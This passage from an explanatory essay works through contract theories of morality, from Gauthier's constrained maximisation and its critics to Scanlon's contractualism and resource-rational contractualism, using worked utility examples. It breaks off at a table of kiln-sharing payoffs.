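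Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. If half the population is constrained, Nadia's expected utility is about 0.43 if she is constrained and 0.40 if she is not. Her advantage from being constrained disappears when the constrained share falls to a third.

It is hard to say how accurately people judge one another. Murray assumes 80 per cent accuracy and admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary. He cites psychological studies in which observers blamed bad behaviour on circumstances if the person was attractive, but on the person if they were unattractive. In his calculations, defectors do better as people's judgements become less accurate.

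Another difficulty is that the formula treats the number of constrained people, and so r, as fixed. If the others are rational too, they choose their dispositions by the same calculation, and r depends on what they decide. With the numbers above, newcomers have a reason to be constrained if everyone else is, and a reason not to be if nobody else is. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's derivation therefore covers only a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. It may explain why Nadia should be honest in an honest town, but not how rational people who all start out unconstrained would become constrained.

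### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Even where constraint benefits Nadia, the benefit comes from her disposition. When she packs her parcel, she still loses a third of a point by putting the coffee in. Gauthier needs to show that she acts rationally in putting it in, not just that she was lucky or clever to become the sort of person who does.

Gauthier relies on the idea that if a rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that express them. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this the Inheritance Principle. On the usual self-interest theory, an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. Gauthier instead applies this test to dispositions, and counts an act as rational if it results from a disposition that can be expected to be best for the agent to have.

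Derek Parfit thought that it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other defends himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. By Gauthier's principle, it would be rational for the threat-ignorer to refuse and die.

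Gauthier at first accepted this, but later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. In Parfit's modified story, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, and ignoring threats has already saved the islander's life once. Acquiring the disposition therefore did make his life go better, so Gauthier's revised principle still tells him to keep the coconut.

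Gauthier could retreat again and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while *having* it makes one's life go better. The islander may then hand over the coconut. But the new principle no longer supports keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps Nadia while she is negotiating with Tom. Once the deal is done and nobody is watching, she would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to post an empty box.

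Gauthier's other defence comes from his work on nuclear deterrence. He argues that if it is rational to adopt a policy, we can't consistently call the actions it requires irrational. Parfit answers that the benefits of the policy don't depend on those actions. Tom sends his tea because he can see that Nadia is trustworthy, not because she then sends him coffee. Parfit calls acts like hers unwelcome side effects of a useful state. In another of his cases, a man whose children are being threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats won't work on him. While drugged, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was sensible, but it is very hard to believe that this made burning the manuscripts rational.

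Darwall traces the dispute to different views about where a theory of rationality should begin. In his version of the self-interest theory, Parfit begins with the aim that one's life go as well as possible, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so there is no reason to expect the two judgements to agree. Gauthier begins with an ideal of the rational person and works out which acts are rational by asking what that person would do. Darwall compares this to Kant's ethics, which he reads as starting from an account of the good will. He also finds a tension in Gauthier's argument, because Gauthier recommends constraint on the ground that it serves the agent's aims, which is where Parfit begins.

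The philosopher Edward McClennen proposes another route, called resolute choice. Suppose that Nadia posts her coffee first and Tom posts his tea after it arrives. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what he will want to do later and adopts only plans that he expects to carry out. If Tom is sophisticated, he foresees that he would keep the tea, so he can't sincerely promise to send it, and if Nadia can tell, she won't post her coffee. A resolute chooser picks the plan that is best as a whole and sticks to it. If Tom is resolute, he sends the tea because doing so was part of his plan, without needing a drug, a habit or a new desire.

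Resolute choice conflicts with a standard assumption of decision theory that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. That makes it a serious candidate for a constraint that is not a preference. Tom's plan limits how he acts on his ranking of the outcomes, but doesn't change the ranking.

But Tom still prefers having both the coffee and the tea. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks why someone with that preference should keep to his resolution once he has the coffee. McClennen can reply that resolute people do better than sophisticated ones, judged by the preferences they share. Parfit's objection applies to this reply too, because Tom still loses as much by sending the tea, even if it is good to be resolute.

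### Preferring to comply

MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier never settled what a constrained maximiser's disposition is, and that neither of the available answers gives him everything he wants.

The disposition could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes Nadia send the coffee whatever she prefers at the time. Many of Gauthier's remarks suggest this, including his statement that she knows she is not choosing the maximising action. But he also says that rational choice maximises the satisfaction of present preferences, and that moral people comply voluntarily. If the mechanism overrides Nadia's preferences, her act is neither rational by his definition nor voluntary in the ordinary sense. MacIntosh describes her as having rationally caused herself to behave irrationally. The mechanism also has to be permanent, because otherwise she would switch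 it off once it had served its purpose.

Alternatively, the disposition could be a new preference. Nadia comes to care about dealing fairly with people who care about the same thing, enough to outweigh the gain from cheating them. If cheating such a person now lowers her utility by 0.4, then when Tom sends tea, sending an empty box is worth 0.6 to her and sending coffee 0.67, so she sends coffee. Her act is voluntary and maximises her utility. But she is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, since her best reply to a fair trader is now to trade fairly. Nor is she constrained, since she is doing what she most wants to do.

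MacIntosh recommends the new preference. Its penalty of 0.4 looks just like the 500 that Marta subtracted for breaking her word, but Gauthier's argument would explain where the penalty came from. Nadia's original preferences, which had no moral content, gave her a reason to acquire it. So a reductionist could accept that moral constraints end up as preferences and still claim to have justified them to someone who began with no moral preferences.

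Like any finite penalty, the new preference could be outweighed, for example if Nadia had promised to send gold instead of coffee. It is also unclear whether she could acquire the preference for the reason Gauthier gives her. MacIntosh (2013) argues that a theory of rationality can avoid contradiction in these situations only if it tells people to revise their aims first. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would have to come to care more about keeping promises than about their original goals. He expects many philosophers to call this bad faith. Someone who decides to value honesty because honest people get better deals seems to value the deals rather than honesty itself. Chiotis (2012) similarly complains in *Morals by Convention* that Gauthier does not explain how people internalise the disposition.

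If Nadia does not come to prefer compliance, she needs some other reason to send the coffee. She might send it because she agreed to and Tom is relying on her. This would be what Sen called commitment. Sen once suggested that people in a prisoner's dilemma might act *as if* they preferred to co-operate, and MacIntosh asks why they should act that way when they don't have that preference. An ordinary moral answer is that cheating would be unfair to Tom. Gauthier can't use that answer, because he set out to show that fairness binds people who don't yet care about it.

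### Hobbes's sovereign and Binmore's equilibria

Changing Nadia's circumstances, but not her preferences, can also avoid the dilemma. Hobbes tells the Foole that people who break agreements can stay in society only through other people's mistakes, and he wants a sovereign to punish them. In the parcel game, a fine of more than 1/3 for sending an empty box makes it better for Nadia to send the coffee, whatever Tom does. She needs no new disposition, just as the skipper in the fishing example needed no quota once there was a fine.

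The fine works only if someone can catch her. In *Contractarianism*, Moehler recalls the ring of Gyges in Plato's *Republic*, which makes its wearer invisible. Glaucon claims that a moral person with the ring would steal as freely as an immoral one. Gauthier wanted to improve on Hobbes by finding a constraint that people apply to themselves, but his argument also depends on what others can see. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier seems to admit that a purely economic agent with the ring would have no reason to be fair.

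The economist Ken Binmore thinks that rational players defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and that moral rules belong to the repeated games that make up most of social life. In those games, the rules help people settle on an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

Suppose that after each swap there is a chance d that Nadia and Tom will trade again, and that each will stop sending anything once the other has cheated. If both are honest, each gets 2/3 every time. If Nadia cheats, she gets 1 now and 1/3 in every later round. Honesty is at least as good for her if

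(2/3)/(1 − d) ≥ 1 + d(1/3)/(1 − d),

which holds when d is at least 1/2. So if they are at least as likely as not to trade again, honest trading is an equilibrium. Never trading is an equilibrium too, and there are many others with different terms of trade. On Binmore's view, shared ideas of fairness help people to pick one of them.

This account needs only ordinary preferences, and it explains why people follow moral rules without supposing that they ever act against their interests. Moehler classes it as moral conventionalism, a tradition going back to Hume. Chiotis also proposes replacing Gauthier's disposition with conventions that grow out of repeated dealings. But the account stops supporting the rule when the future no longer matters. If Nadia is about to retire and this is her last parcel, the account implies that she should send an empty box, yet most people think she would still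 owe Tom the coffee. Hume's answer, as Moehler describes it, is that people who follow a convention for long enough come to value it for its own sake. That may well be how people become honest, but it brings back a moral preference.

In experiments, people co-operate even in games played only once. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) explains this with a model in which a player believes the other may detect a decision to cheat. Suppose Nadia expects Tom to send tea, but thinks that if she decided to cheat, there is a chance *a* that he would sense it and send nothing. Cheating is then worth (1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × 1/3 to her. If *a* is above 1/2, this is less than the 2/3 she gets from honesty. The model reproduces many regularities in how people play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. It uses Gauthier's idea of translucency but doesn't include a constraint. Nadia is honest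 because she thinks cheating would probably fail, and she would cheat if she were sure that Tom couldn't tell.

### People with nothing to bargain with

If constraints come from agreements that benefit everyone who makes them, they may not protect people whom nobody gains by including. Gauthier's account of what bargainers would agree to illustrates this. Suppose Nadia can earn 10 alone, Tom can earn 30 alone, and together they can earn 100. Each can claim at most the total minus what the other would earn alone, so Nadia can claim up to 70 and Tom up to 90. Gauthier measures each person's concession as a fraction of the difference between this maximum claim and what they would earn alone. His principle, minimax relative concession, makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. Here both concede half, so Nadia gets 40 and Tom gets 60.

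Now suppose that Nadia is ill and can earn nothing, alone or with Tom, while Tom earns 30 with or without her. Cooperating produces no gain to divide, so the principle gives her nothing, and he has no reason to constrain himself for her sake. Gauthier does rule out improving one's own starting position by worsening someone else's. This would stop Tom from robbing Nadia before they bargain, but it wouldn't require him to support her. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

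Etieyibo (2009), in *David Gauthier's Moral Contractarianism and the Problem of Secession*, focuses on people who used to be productive and no longer are. On Gauthier's theory, the better-off have no reason to keep co-operating with them if they expect to lose enough by it, and may in effect secede. Etieyibo blames this on the theory's narrow idea of rationality, which includes preferences about outcomes but not preferences about the acts themselves. If Tom values the act of standing by Nadia, a former partner, or sees abandoning her as a betrayal, it can be rational for him to support her even though he loses by it.

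This is a plausible description of many people who look after the sick. But it adds to Tom's preferences the sort of concern that Gauthier deliberately left out. It also protects Nadia only if Tom has that concern, whereas a moral constraint was supposed to hold whether or not he felt loyal. Etieyibo accepts that if the symbolic meaning of the acts for Tom favours leaving Nadia, it is rational for him to leave.

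Moehler defends contract theories like Gauthier's by limiting where they apply. Many people already share moral ideals, and conventionalists and contractualists can build on these. Contractualists, for example, assume that people want to be able to justify their conduct to one another. Moehler reserves the purely instrumental theory for deeply divided societies, where people's moral views conflict or are missing but everyone still wants lasting peace. He thinks it is the only defensible approach under certain conditions of that kind. A community that believes in caring for the sick can therefore continue to do so for its own reasons, without first showing that this serves its members' interests.

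This answers the charge that contract theory would abolish such care. It helps less when the groups disagree about the care of the sick itself, because then they have to settle the matter by what each can gain or lose from peace. Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. Where that is true, everyone has something to bargain with. A newborn or a bedridden patient can't threaten anybody's peace, and would depend on someone stronger who already cared what happened to them.

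## Scanlon's desire to justify oneself to others

A person who has nothing to bargain with can still object to how others treat her. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a contract theory on such objections and called it contractualism. He first set it out in an essay for *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection edited by Sen and Williams (1982).

Scanlon imagines people who all want to find rules that everyone can agree to live by. An act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that none of these people could reasonably reject. The agreement must be informed, so nobody may rely on superstition or on false beliefs about an act's consequences. It must also be unforced, which for Scanlon means that no side gets better terms because it can hold out longer. This excludes the bargaining strength that matters so much in Gauthier's theory.

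Suppose Dana owns a dye works, and Viktor, who is bedridden, gets his drinking water from the stream below it. Dana can filter her waste for $3,000 a year or release it untreated, which would damage Viktor's liver. Viktor could reasonably reject a rule that let her release it. Dana might object to a rule that made her pay for the filter, but Scanlon thinks it's unreasonable to reject a rule because it burdens you when every alternative would burden other people much more. So releasing the waste is wrong, even though Viktor can't help or hurt Dana.

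The test doesn't require people to be able to complain for themselves, as Viktor can. A trustee could object on behalf of a newborn. Scanlon suggests that we can owe a being a justification only if things can go better or worse for it, its good is similar enough to ours to compare, and there is something it is like to be it. A tomato plant can do well or badly but has no point of view, so nobody owes it a justification.

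Scanlon also wanted to explain why people care about right and wrong. Utilitarians can explain this by appealing to sympathy. But when an article on famine by the philosopher Peter Singer convinced Scanlon that he ought to give more, he noticed that the thought of how much good he could do was separate from the thought that it would be wrong not to help when helping would cost him so little. He traced the second thought to a desire to be able to justify his conduct to other people on grounds they could not reasonably reject. He doesn't think everyone is born with this desire. Moral education cultivates it, and he thinks it is strong enough in most adults that they would make considerable sacrifices rather than admit that their conduct is unjustifiable.

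### Writing the desire into a utility function

If this is a desire like any other, we can give it a term in Dana's utility function:

utility = own ends + w × J.

Here J is 1 if she could justify her act to everyone it affects and 0 otherwise, and w is how strongly she wants to be able to justify it. Suppose her own ends consist of money, measured in thousands of dollars, and w is 5. Filtering is worth −3 + 5 = 2 and releasing the waste is worth 0 + 0 = 0, so she filters.

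Now a fashion house offers Dana an order worth an extra $9,000, which she can finish in time only if she switches the filter off. Releasing the waste then has a utility of 9 and filtering it has a utility of 2, so she releases it. The money doesn't make the act justifiable, since losing $12,000 is still minor compared with a ruined liver. She would give up justifiability for any gain above $5,000.

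The filter's cost to her can also affect J. If paying for it would leave her children without food, she might be able to reasonably reject a rule requiring it. So the same expense can enter the function in two places, but only its effect on J bears on whether she does wrong.

A defender of the function can say that the price at which Dana releases the waste is a fact about her, not about morality. J stays at 0 however much the fashion house pays, so the release remains wrong, and the function correctly describes someone who knows this and does it anyway. Scanlon expected there to be such people, and thought that the desire is not weak in itself but is easily deflected by self-interest and self-deception. Self-deception would enter the model through Dana's beliefs. If she talks herself into believing there is a 50 per cent chance that Viktor has another water supply, releasing the waste has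 an expected value of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and she switches the filter off without any order from the fashion house.

This is a good defence of the function as an account of what moves people. But accepting it means giving up the claim that the function represents the constraint, because the act with the highest total can be one that the constraint forbids. We can say that Dana did wrong only because we recorded J separately from the total. Raising w would increase the gain needed for a forbidden act to have the highest total, as a larger penalty did for Marta, but a large enough gain would still be sufficient.

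### When the desire is missing

Some people may not care about justifying themselves. In *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, Copp (2010) describes Aurelia, who notices on a crowded bus that the old man beside her is about to lose his wallet. She sees that the right thing would be to warn him, but also that she could take the wallet without getting caught, and she asks why she should do the right thing. In the model, her w is 0. If her reasons come only from the terms in her utility function, she has no reason to leave the wallet alone.

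Scanlon gave part of an answer in his 1982 essay. His test concerns what people could reject *if* they were looking for rules acceptable to all, and it applies even to people who aren't looking for such rules. So the theft would be wrong whatever Aurelia wants. Scanlon thought it made sense for a moral requirement to apply to someone whose desires and interests give her no reason to comply, and he left open whether she might have some other kind of reason. He thought a moral theory has to explain the reasons that morality gives to people who care about it.

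That is a modest and defensible aim, but it fits awkwardly with the function. Scanlon also wrote in Sen and Williams's collection that a good theory must not make caring about morality look like "a simple special preference", similar to a fetish or an unusual taste. But a weight that is 5 for Dana and 0 for Aurelia looks much like a taste. Someone who doesn't care for opera isn't making a mistake, and nothing in the function implies that Aurelia is making one.

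### Where the value of J comes from

Suppose Viktor's daughter connects his house to the mains, and nobody else uses the stream. Releasing the waste now harms no one, so J rises to 1 and the act is worth 5, against 2 for filtering. Dana's ends and the strength of her desire have not changed. Her choice has changed because Viktor could no longer object to the release, and we could not have predicted this from her utilities.

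Viktor's preferences don't settle the value of J either. He might accept the illness for the sake of the jobs at the dye works. Scanlon wouldn't call that unreasonable, but it wouldn't be unreasonable for Viktor to refuse, and that is enough to cast doubt on a rule that makes people in his position bear the harm. Viktor might also have a strong and rational wish for Dana to paint her factory green. Scanlon distinguishes what a person rationally desires from the interests that other people have to take into account, and we need moral argument to tell which desires give rise to such interests.

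The economist John Harsanyi had proposed calculating what everyone would accept by asking which rule you would prefer if you had an equal chance of being anyone affected by it, with that person's tastes. Suppose that releasing the waste makes cloth cheaper, which benefits each of 1,000 customers by 1, and harms Viktor by 400. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,001 people gains about 0.6 on average, so she would choose a rule that allows the release. Scanlon agrees that a rule must be acceptable from every position, but he denies that this makes the choice a gamble over positions. A person in Viktor's place would have to live with the illness, and having had a chance of being a customer instead would not help him.

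A defender can reply that many ordinary desires depend on facts outside the utility function. Someone who wants to be healthy has a utility function with a term for health, but that function doesn't need to specify what makes people healthy. Similarly, Dana can want to act justifiably and then find out which acts are justifiable. This reply shows that J is a legitimate term.

But the moral reasoning then happens outside the function, and Dana has to finish it before she has a number to enter.

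### Is it about Viktor or about Dana?

Dana wants *her* acts to be justifiable, which can sound like a wish to keep her own hands clean. Howard made a similar complaint about Portmore's explanation of why Vera should refuse to kill.

Scanlon's agents want to be able to justify themselves to others for its own sake. Wanting this only for what one can get by it would certainly be self-regarding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* attributes that strategic wish to followers of Hobbes, who justify themselves to others to win their co-operation. Scanlon's agents also want their justification to be adequate, which is different from wanting approval. Suppose a clever lawyer could persuade Viktor that his illness comes from his diet. Viktor would stop complaining, but Dana would know that the justification was false, and Scanlon says that a person with this desire would not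 be satisfied. She would be satisfied by an adequate justification, even if Viktor was too stubborn to accept it.

Dana's desire is more than a wish for a clear conscience. If she only wanted to feel justified, she would be glad of a pill that made her feel that way while the waste ran into the stream. She wants Viktor to have no good objection, and his objection is about his liver. The desire is hers, but she can't satisfy it without regard to him.

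J has to concern only the act Dana is now choosing. Summing it over her whole life would bring the problem back, as happened when Vera cared about her record.

Even a utility function with the right J doesn't show that contractualism is true. Scanlon admits that the same desire could support a rival theory, on which wrongness is a basic property of acts that has nothing to do with agreement. Informed people would presumably recognise this property and agree not to do acts that have it, so Dana could justify exactly the same conduct. The two theories therefore give Dana the same utilities and differ only in their explanation of J's value. Scanlon objects to the rival theory that such a property would be puzzling, because it is hard to see how an act could have "not-to-be-doneness" built into it.

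### From a desire to a reason

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon stopped basing moral motivation on a desire. According to Copp and Sobel's *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (2002), he had once thought that desires were easier to understand than reasons and that a person generally has a reason to do what will satisfy her desires, but he came to think that he had "got things almost exactly backward".

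Scanlon takes one of his examples from Warren Quinn. A man feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, although he sees nothing good about having radios on. We could assign him a utility of 1 for each radio and predict his behaviour well. But the urge doesn't seem to give him any reason to turn on a radio, and it doesn't involve seeing its object as good in some way, as most desires do. Scanlon concludes that a person desires something, in the ordinary sense, when their attention turns insistently towards considerations that seem to count in its favour. A man who keeps reading advertisements for new computers, and keeps seeing their features as reasons to buy one, has a desire of this kind.

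If that is right, Dana's desire can't be the source of her reason to filter the waste. She has the desire because she sees Viktor's possible objection as a reason, and she still has the reason even on days when she doesn't think of it. Aurelia also has a reason to leave the wallet alone, so a w of 0 would represent her failure to see that reason rather than a difference in taste.

Copp and Sobel doubt that desires depend on reasons in this way. A small child can want its mother to pick it up, and a cat can want things, although neither has the concept of a reason. They also think that Scanlon's opponents can accept much of what he says about motivation. A rational person is disposed to do what she believes she has reason to do, and a follower of Hume can call this disposition a desire, or something like one. The disposition would then be part of the full explanation of what Dana does.

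The point about children and cats is convincing against Scanlon's definition of desire, but the change in his moral theory needs only the claim that some reasons don't come from desires. The proposal about rational people would let us keep a utility function for Dana, with a term for doing what she believes she has reason to do. To fill in that term, we would have to know what she believes about her reasons, and the utilities would have to change if she changed her mind about Viktor's objection.

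### Prichard's dilemma

Scanlon still had to say what the reason is. He thought any answer faces a difficulty, which he named after H. A. Prichard. In 1912, Prichard argued that moral philosophers are mistaken to look for a further reason to do one's duty. *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma* (Rieder, 2015) explains the two ways to go wrong. If we tell Dana not to poison Viktor because it would be wrong, we assume what she wanted explained. If we tell her that she will be happier not poisoning him, we give her an incentive that has little to do with why poisoning people is wrong.

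The same difficulty arises when we label the terms of a utility function, even though the numbers could be the same whichever label we choose. If J is labelled "acts rightly", the function shows that Dana cares about morality but doesn't explain why anyone should. If J is labelled "feels better about herself", the function gives the wrong explanation for her choice.

Scanlon's solution is a relationship he calls mutual recognition, in which people live with one another on terms that none of them could reasonably reject. He thinks this relationship is worth wanting for its own sake. If Dana poisoned Viktor, she would damage that relationship with him, even if he never found out.

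In *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, Hieronymi suspects that the precision of Scanlon's formula and various side issues have obscured the appeal of this answer. On her reading, Scanlon is asking what reason the wrongness of an act gives us not to do it, rather than which desires or feelings make people behave well. For other kinds of requirement, we can find the reason by asking what is lost when someone breaks them. Someone who never flosses risks gum disease, so the advice to floss gets its force from the importance of her health. Bad grammar makes it harder to communicate. Hieronymi says that someone who acts wrongly denies other people their equal standing to help decide the terms on which everyone will live.

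The harm still matters. In her example, it would be wrong for you to stamp on her foot for fun. The pain is part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, since her dentist also causes her pain and does nothing wrong. The pain gives people in her position grounds to reject a rule that allows stamping, and your amusement doesn't give you good enough grounds to reject a rule that forbids it. If you stamp anyway, you hurt her and also treat her as someone whose objections don't count.

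Rieder agrees with appealing to a relationship, but thinks this one is too moral. Mutual recognition consists in treating people permissibly, so it will appeal mainly to those who already want to do that. He finds a better reason in one of Scanlon's own examples, in which a friend tells you that he would steal a kidney for you if you needed one. This is unnerving, because it suggests that he leaves your kidneys alone only because he likes you. Rieder infers that people have good reason to keep their distance from anyone who doesn't recognise the claims of strangers. So Dana has a further reason to recognise Viktor's claims, because doing so helps her have close relationships with other people.

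He sees that this comes close to the other mistake. If a woman says she refrains from murder because it might upset her partner, we don't admire her reason. Rieder therefore keeps both explanations. A good person acts on mutual recognition, and intimacy explains why mutual recognition is worth having even from outside morality. The second explanation is less secure than the first, because someone everybody hates may have no prospect of intimacy however well she behaves. It is a useful additional reason for most people, but if it were the only one, Dana's duty to Viktor would depend on her prospects of intimacy.

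### Rawls on the reasonable and on kinds of desire

John Rawls, the political philosopher whose theory of justice influenced Scanlon's work, distinguished the rational from the reasonable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he calls people rational when they pursue their own ends intelligently, and reasonable when they are willing to propose fair terms of co-operation and keep to them if others do. A skilful swindler, for example, is rational but not reasonable. Unlike Gauthier, Rawls doesn't try to derive the reasonable from the rational.

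Rawls uses self-interest in his best-known thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Behind the veil, Dana would protect Viktor because she might be him. In Scanlon's theory she knows that she owns the dye works, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and takes account of Viktor because she wants to be able to justify herself to him. Rawls could therefore give the parties ordinary self-interested preferences by limiting what they know, whereas Scanlon lets people keep their information and gives them another aim.

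Rawls also sorted desires into three kinds, which Adrian Piper discusses in *The Problem of Moral Motivation*. We can describe an object-dependent desire, such as Dana's desire for a warm house, without mentioning any moral or rational principle. To describe a principle-dependent desire, we have to mention such a principle. It may be a principle of rationality, as when Dana wants to choose the most effective means to her ends, or of reasonableness, as when she wants to treat her neighbours fairly. A conception-dependent desire is a desire to live up to an ideal of a person or a society. Dana might want to be a good citizen among equals, for example, and want to act fairly because that is part of being one.

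For Rawls, a principle-dependent desire gets its weight from the principle, not from how strongly the person feels it. Suppose Dana is tired one evening and hardly cares about Viktor. According to Rawls, her wish to treat him fairly counts for as much as ever, whereas her wish for a warm house would count for less if she felt it less strongly.

Piper questions how this weight differs from psychological strength. It is hard to see how the weight could move Dana to switch the filter on without affecting her state of mind. But if it does affect her state of mind, we might as well say that she has several desires and acts on the strongest. Piper adds that all three kinds are still desires, and that a person may happen to lack any of them. Rawls himself said that once we admit desires that depend on principles and ideals, "the class of possible motives is wide open".

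Freeman (1991), in *Contractualism, moral motivation, and practical reason*, had instead developed Scanlon's account to make sense of Kant's ideas that moral reasons are of a special kind and that moral motives have their basis in practical reason. He argues that Humean accounts of motivation can't explain why moral reasons and obligations are so stringent. His argument fits the problem with w. When Dana's desire weakens, w × J gets smaller, but her obligation to Viktor doesn't seem to get weaker.

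A principle-dependent desire is a preference in Hausman's sense, since someone who wants to act fairly can rank her options with that in mind. It can also appear in a utility function, provided that she is willing to trade fairness for other things at some rate. But that rate would have to be a fact about her, estimated from her choices. On Rawls's account the principle sets the rate, so an estimate from choices she made when tired would be wrong about what her desire commits her to, even if it predicted her later choices when tired very well. Piper's question shows that Rawls uses "weight" for two things, how much a consideration should count and how much it will move someone. A utility function can represent either, but it can't represent both with the same number when they differ.

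### What Scanlon changed in 2025

Scanlon returned to the theory in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a colloquium at New York University in October 2025. He suggests there that both his specific formula and the name "contractualism" may have been mistakes. The name suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles.

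Scanlon now asks whether people have sufficient reason to accept moral principles as standards that normally override other considerations, rather than asking for the "motivational basis" of morality. Accepting these principles includes accepting them as limits on what one may demand of others, so the question applies to Viktor as much as to Dana. He still answers that we have good reason to want to live with others on terms that take everyone's reasons into account. He doesn't see how to go deeper than that, and calls claims about reasons the bedrock of the theory, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand".

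The paper also explains how this differs from the approaches of Gauthier and the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. For Gaus, each person must have reason, by her own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule at all. A requirement to help the sick therefore fails if one person thinks they don't deserve help. Scanlon calls his form of justification interactive, because a person's reasons for rejecting a principle must be sufficient once she has taken other people's reasons into account, so Dana can't reject the filter just because she doesn't care about Viktor.

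This makes the theory very demanding. Derek Parfit described a case in which Grey could give White an organ, shortening his own life by a few years and lengthening White's by many more. If White can reject any principle that burdens him more than the alternative would burden Grey, Grey must give up the organ. Scanlon replies that we have to compare whole principles rather than single acts. Under a principle that gives organs to whoever would gain most from them, White would have to give up his new organ as soon as someone else needed it more. No one could count on keeping their organs, and White would be much less certain to get the extra years he hoped for. So Scanlon thinks White doesn't have sufficient reason to reject the principle that lets Grey keep his organ, though he accepts that others may disagree.

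### Letting the numbers count

The largest revision concerns the number of people affected. Scanlon used to compare objections only in pairs, one person's against another's. Suppose a rescuer can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another before the tide comes in. Each of the six has an equally strong reason to want to be saved, so every comparison is a tie, and he had trouble explaining why the rescuer should save the five.

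Scanlon now thinks that comparing people's reasons in pairs was itself a mistake, because a person deciding whether to reject a principle has to consider everyone's reasons. If the lone stranger considers rejecting a principle that tells the rescuer to save the five, each of the five has an equally strong reason against rejecting it. His reason balances one of theirs and four remain, so it would be unreasonable for him to reject the principle.

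It is harder to show that someone in the larger group can reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group. Suppose W, X, Y and Z are on one rock and A, B and C are on another. W can object only on her own behalf, and the reasons of A, B and C count against hers. But if W rejects the principle, X, Y and Z will live too. Their reasons balance those of A, B and C, so W's reason is unopposed and is enough to reject the principle.

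The method gives the same answer as counting lives, but it doesn't add the lives up into a total for the rescuer to maximise. The reasons of X, Y and Z weaken W's objection without becoming part of it. Similarly, many people with small complaints can't combine them into one large complaint, because no single person has it.

Small complaints can still add up as reasons against someone else's objection, and Scanlon needs to limit this. In an example from his earlier work, a technician at a television station is in great pain, and the only way to help him is to interrupt a football match watched by a very large number of people. Most of us think the station should help him. But if his pain counts for 10,000 and each viewer's enjoyment for 1, the enjoyment of a million viewers outweighs his pain, and the match continues.

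Scanlon answers that the viewers' enjoyment is not relevant to this decision. It is relevant to other decisions, such as when to shut the transmitter down for routine maintenance. The station should choose an hour when few people are watching. If the audience can be as large as we like, no fixed value for a viewer's enjoyment gives both results. Any value above zero will outweigh the technician's pain once the audience is large enough, and a value of zero gives the station no reason to do its maintenance when few people are watching. A modeller could redescribe the outcome as "enjoyment while a technician suffers" and give that a value of zero, but she would already have to know which enjoyments are relevant. Scanlon concedes that this is broadly a moral question and that relying on an answer to it makes his theory less explanatory.

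Scanlon also admits that some of the comparisons are unclear. It seems obvious that Grey may keep his organ, but much less obvious how the reasons for and against the principle balance out, so the theory explains something clear by something less clear. He defends the theory by asking what the alternative would be. If we just say that Grey has a right to his organ, we still have to tell White why he should accept that.

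The theory requires only that we can answer whether a reason is sufficient to reject a principle, given the opposing reasons, without assigning each reason a number. Scanlon thinks some of these questions may have no determinate answer. In those cases, there is no fact about whether J is 0 or 1, so Dana's utility function is undefined, and learning more about her preferences wouldn't change that.

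## Resource-rational contractualism: agreement computed from utilities

In Scanlon's theory, Dana has to work out by moral argument whether Viktor could reasonably reject what she is doing, and her utility function only records the answer. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, the cognitive scientists Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman propose that people often judge an act by asking what everyone it affects would agree to if they could bargain about it. The answer depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose, which utilities can represent, so calculation could replace much of the moral argument.

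Resource-rational contractualism is a theory of how people make moral judgements, whereas Gauthier and Scanlon wanted to know which constraints are justified. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and thought. People can rarely get everyone together to negotiate, so they need shortcuts for estimating what everyone would agree to.

One shortcut, called virtual bargaining, is to imagine the negotiation. If you are hungry and know that your co-worker keeps granola bars in her desk, you can decide whether to take one by imagining what she would say. A doctor who operates on an unconscious patient after a car crash similarly relies on a guess about what the patient would say. Following what people agreed to in similar past cases takes even less effort.

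People can also save effort by making one agreement that covers many cases. Two friends may settle, usually without discussing it, how much weight each should give the other's interests, and then do whatever gives the highest weighted total. Or they may settle on a rule, such as "I'll pick up the kids every Wednesday". A rule is worth having if the effort it saves outweighs the harm done when it leads to a bad choice.

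A weighted total is a utility function, and a rule is a constraint on acts. If both approximate the same agreement, we can explain why people use each, and we don't have to reduce either to the other.

### A sum and a product

Suppose two potters, Priya and Leo, could save money by sharing a kiln. Only two schedules would suit them. On the weekday schedule, Priya has the kiln from Monday to Friday and Leo has it at weekends. On the alternating schedule, they take turns. The table shows how much utility each would gain compared with no agreement.

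| | Priya | Leo | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday schedule | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Alternating schedule | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

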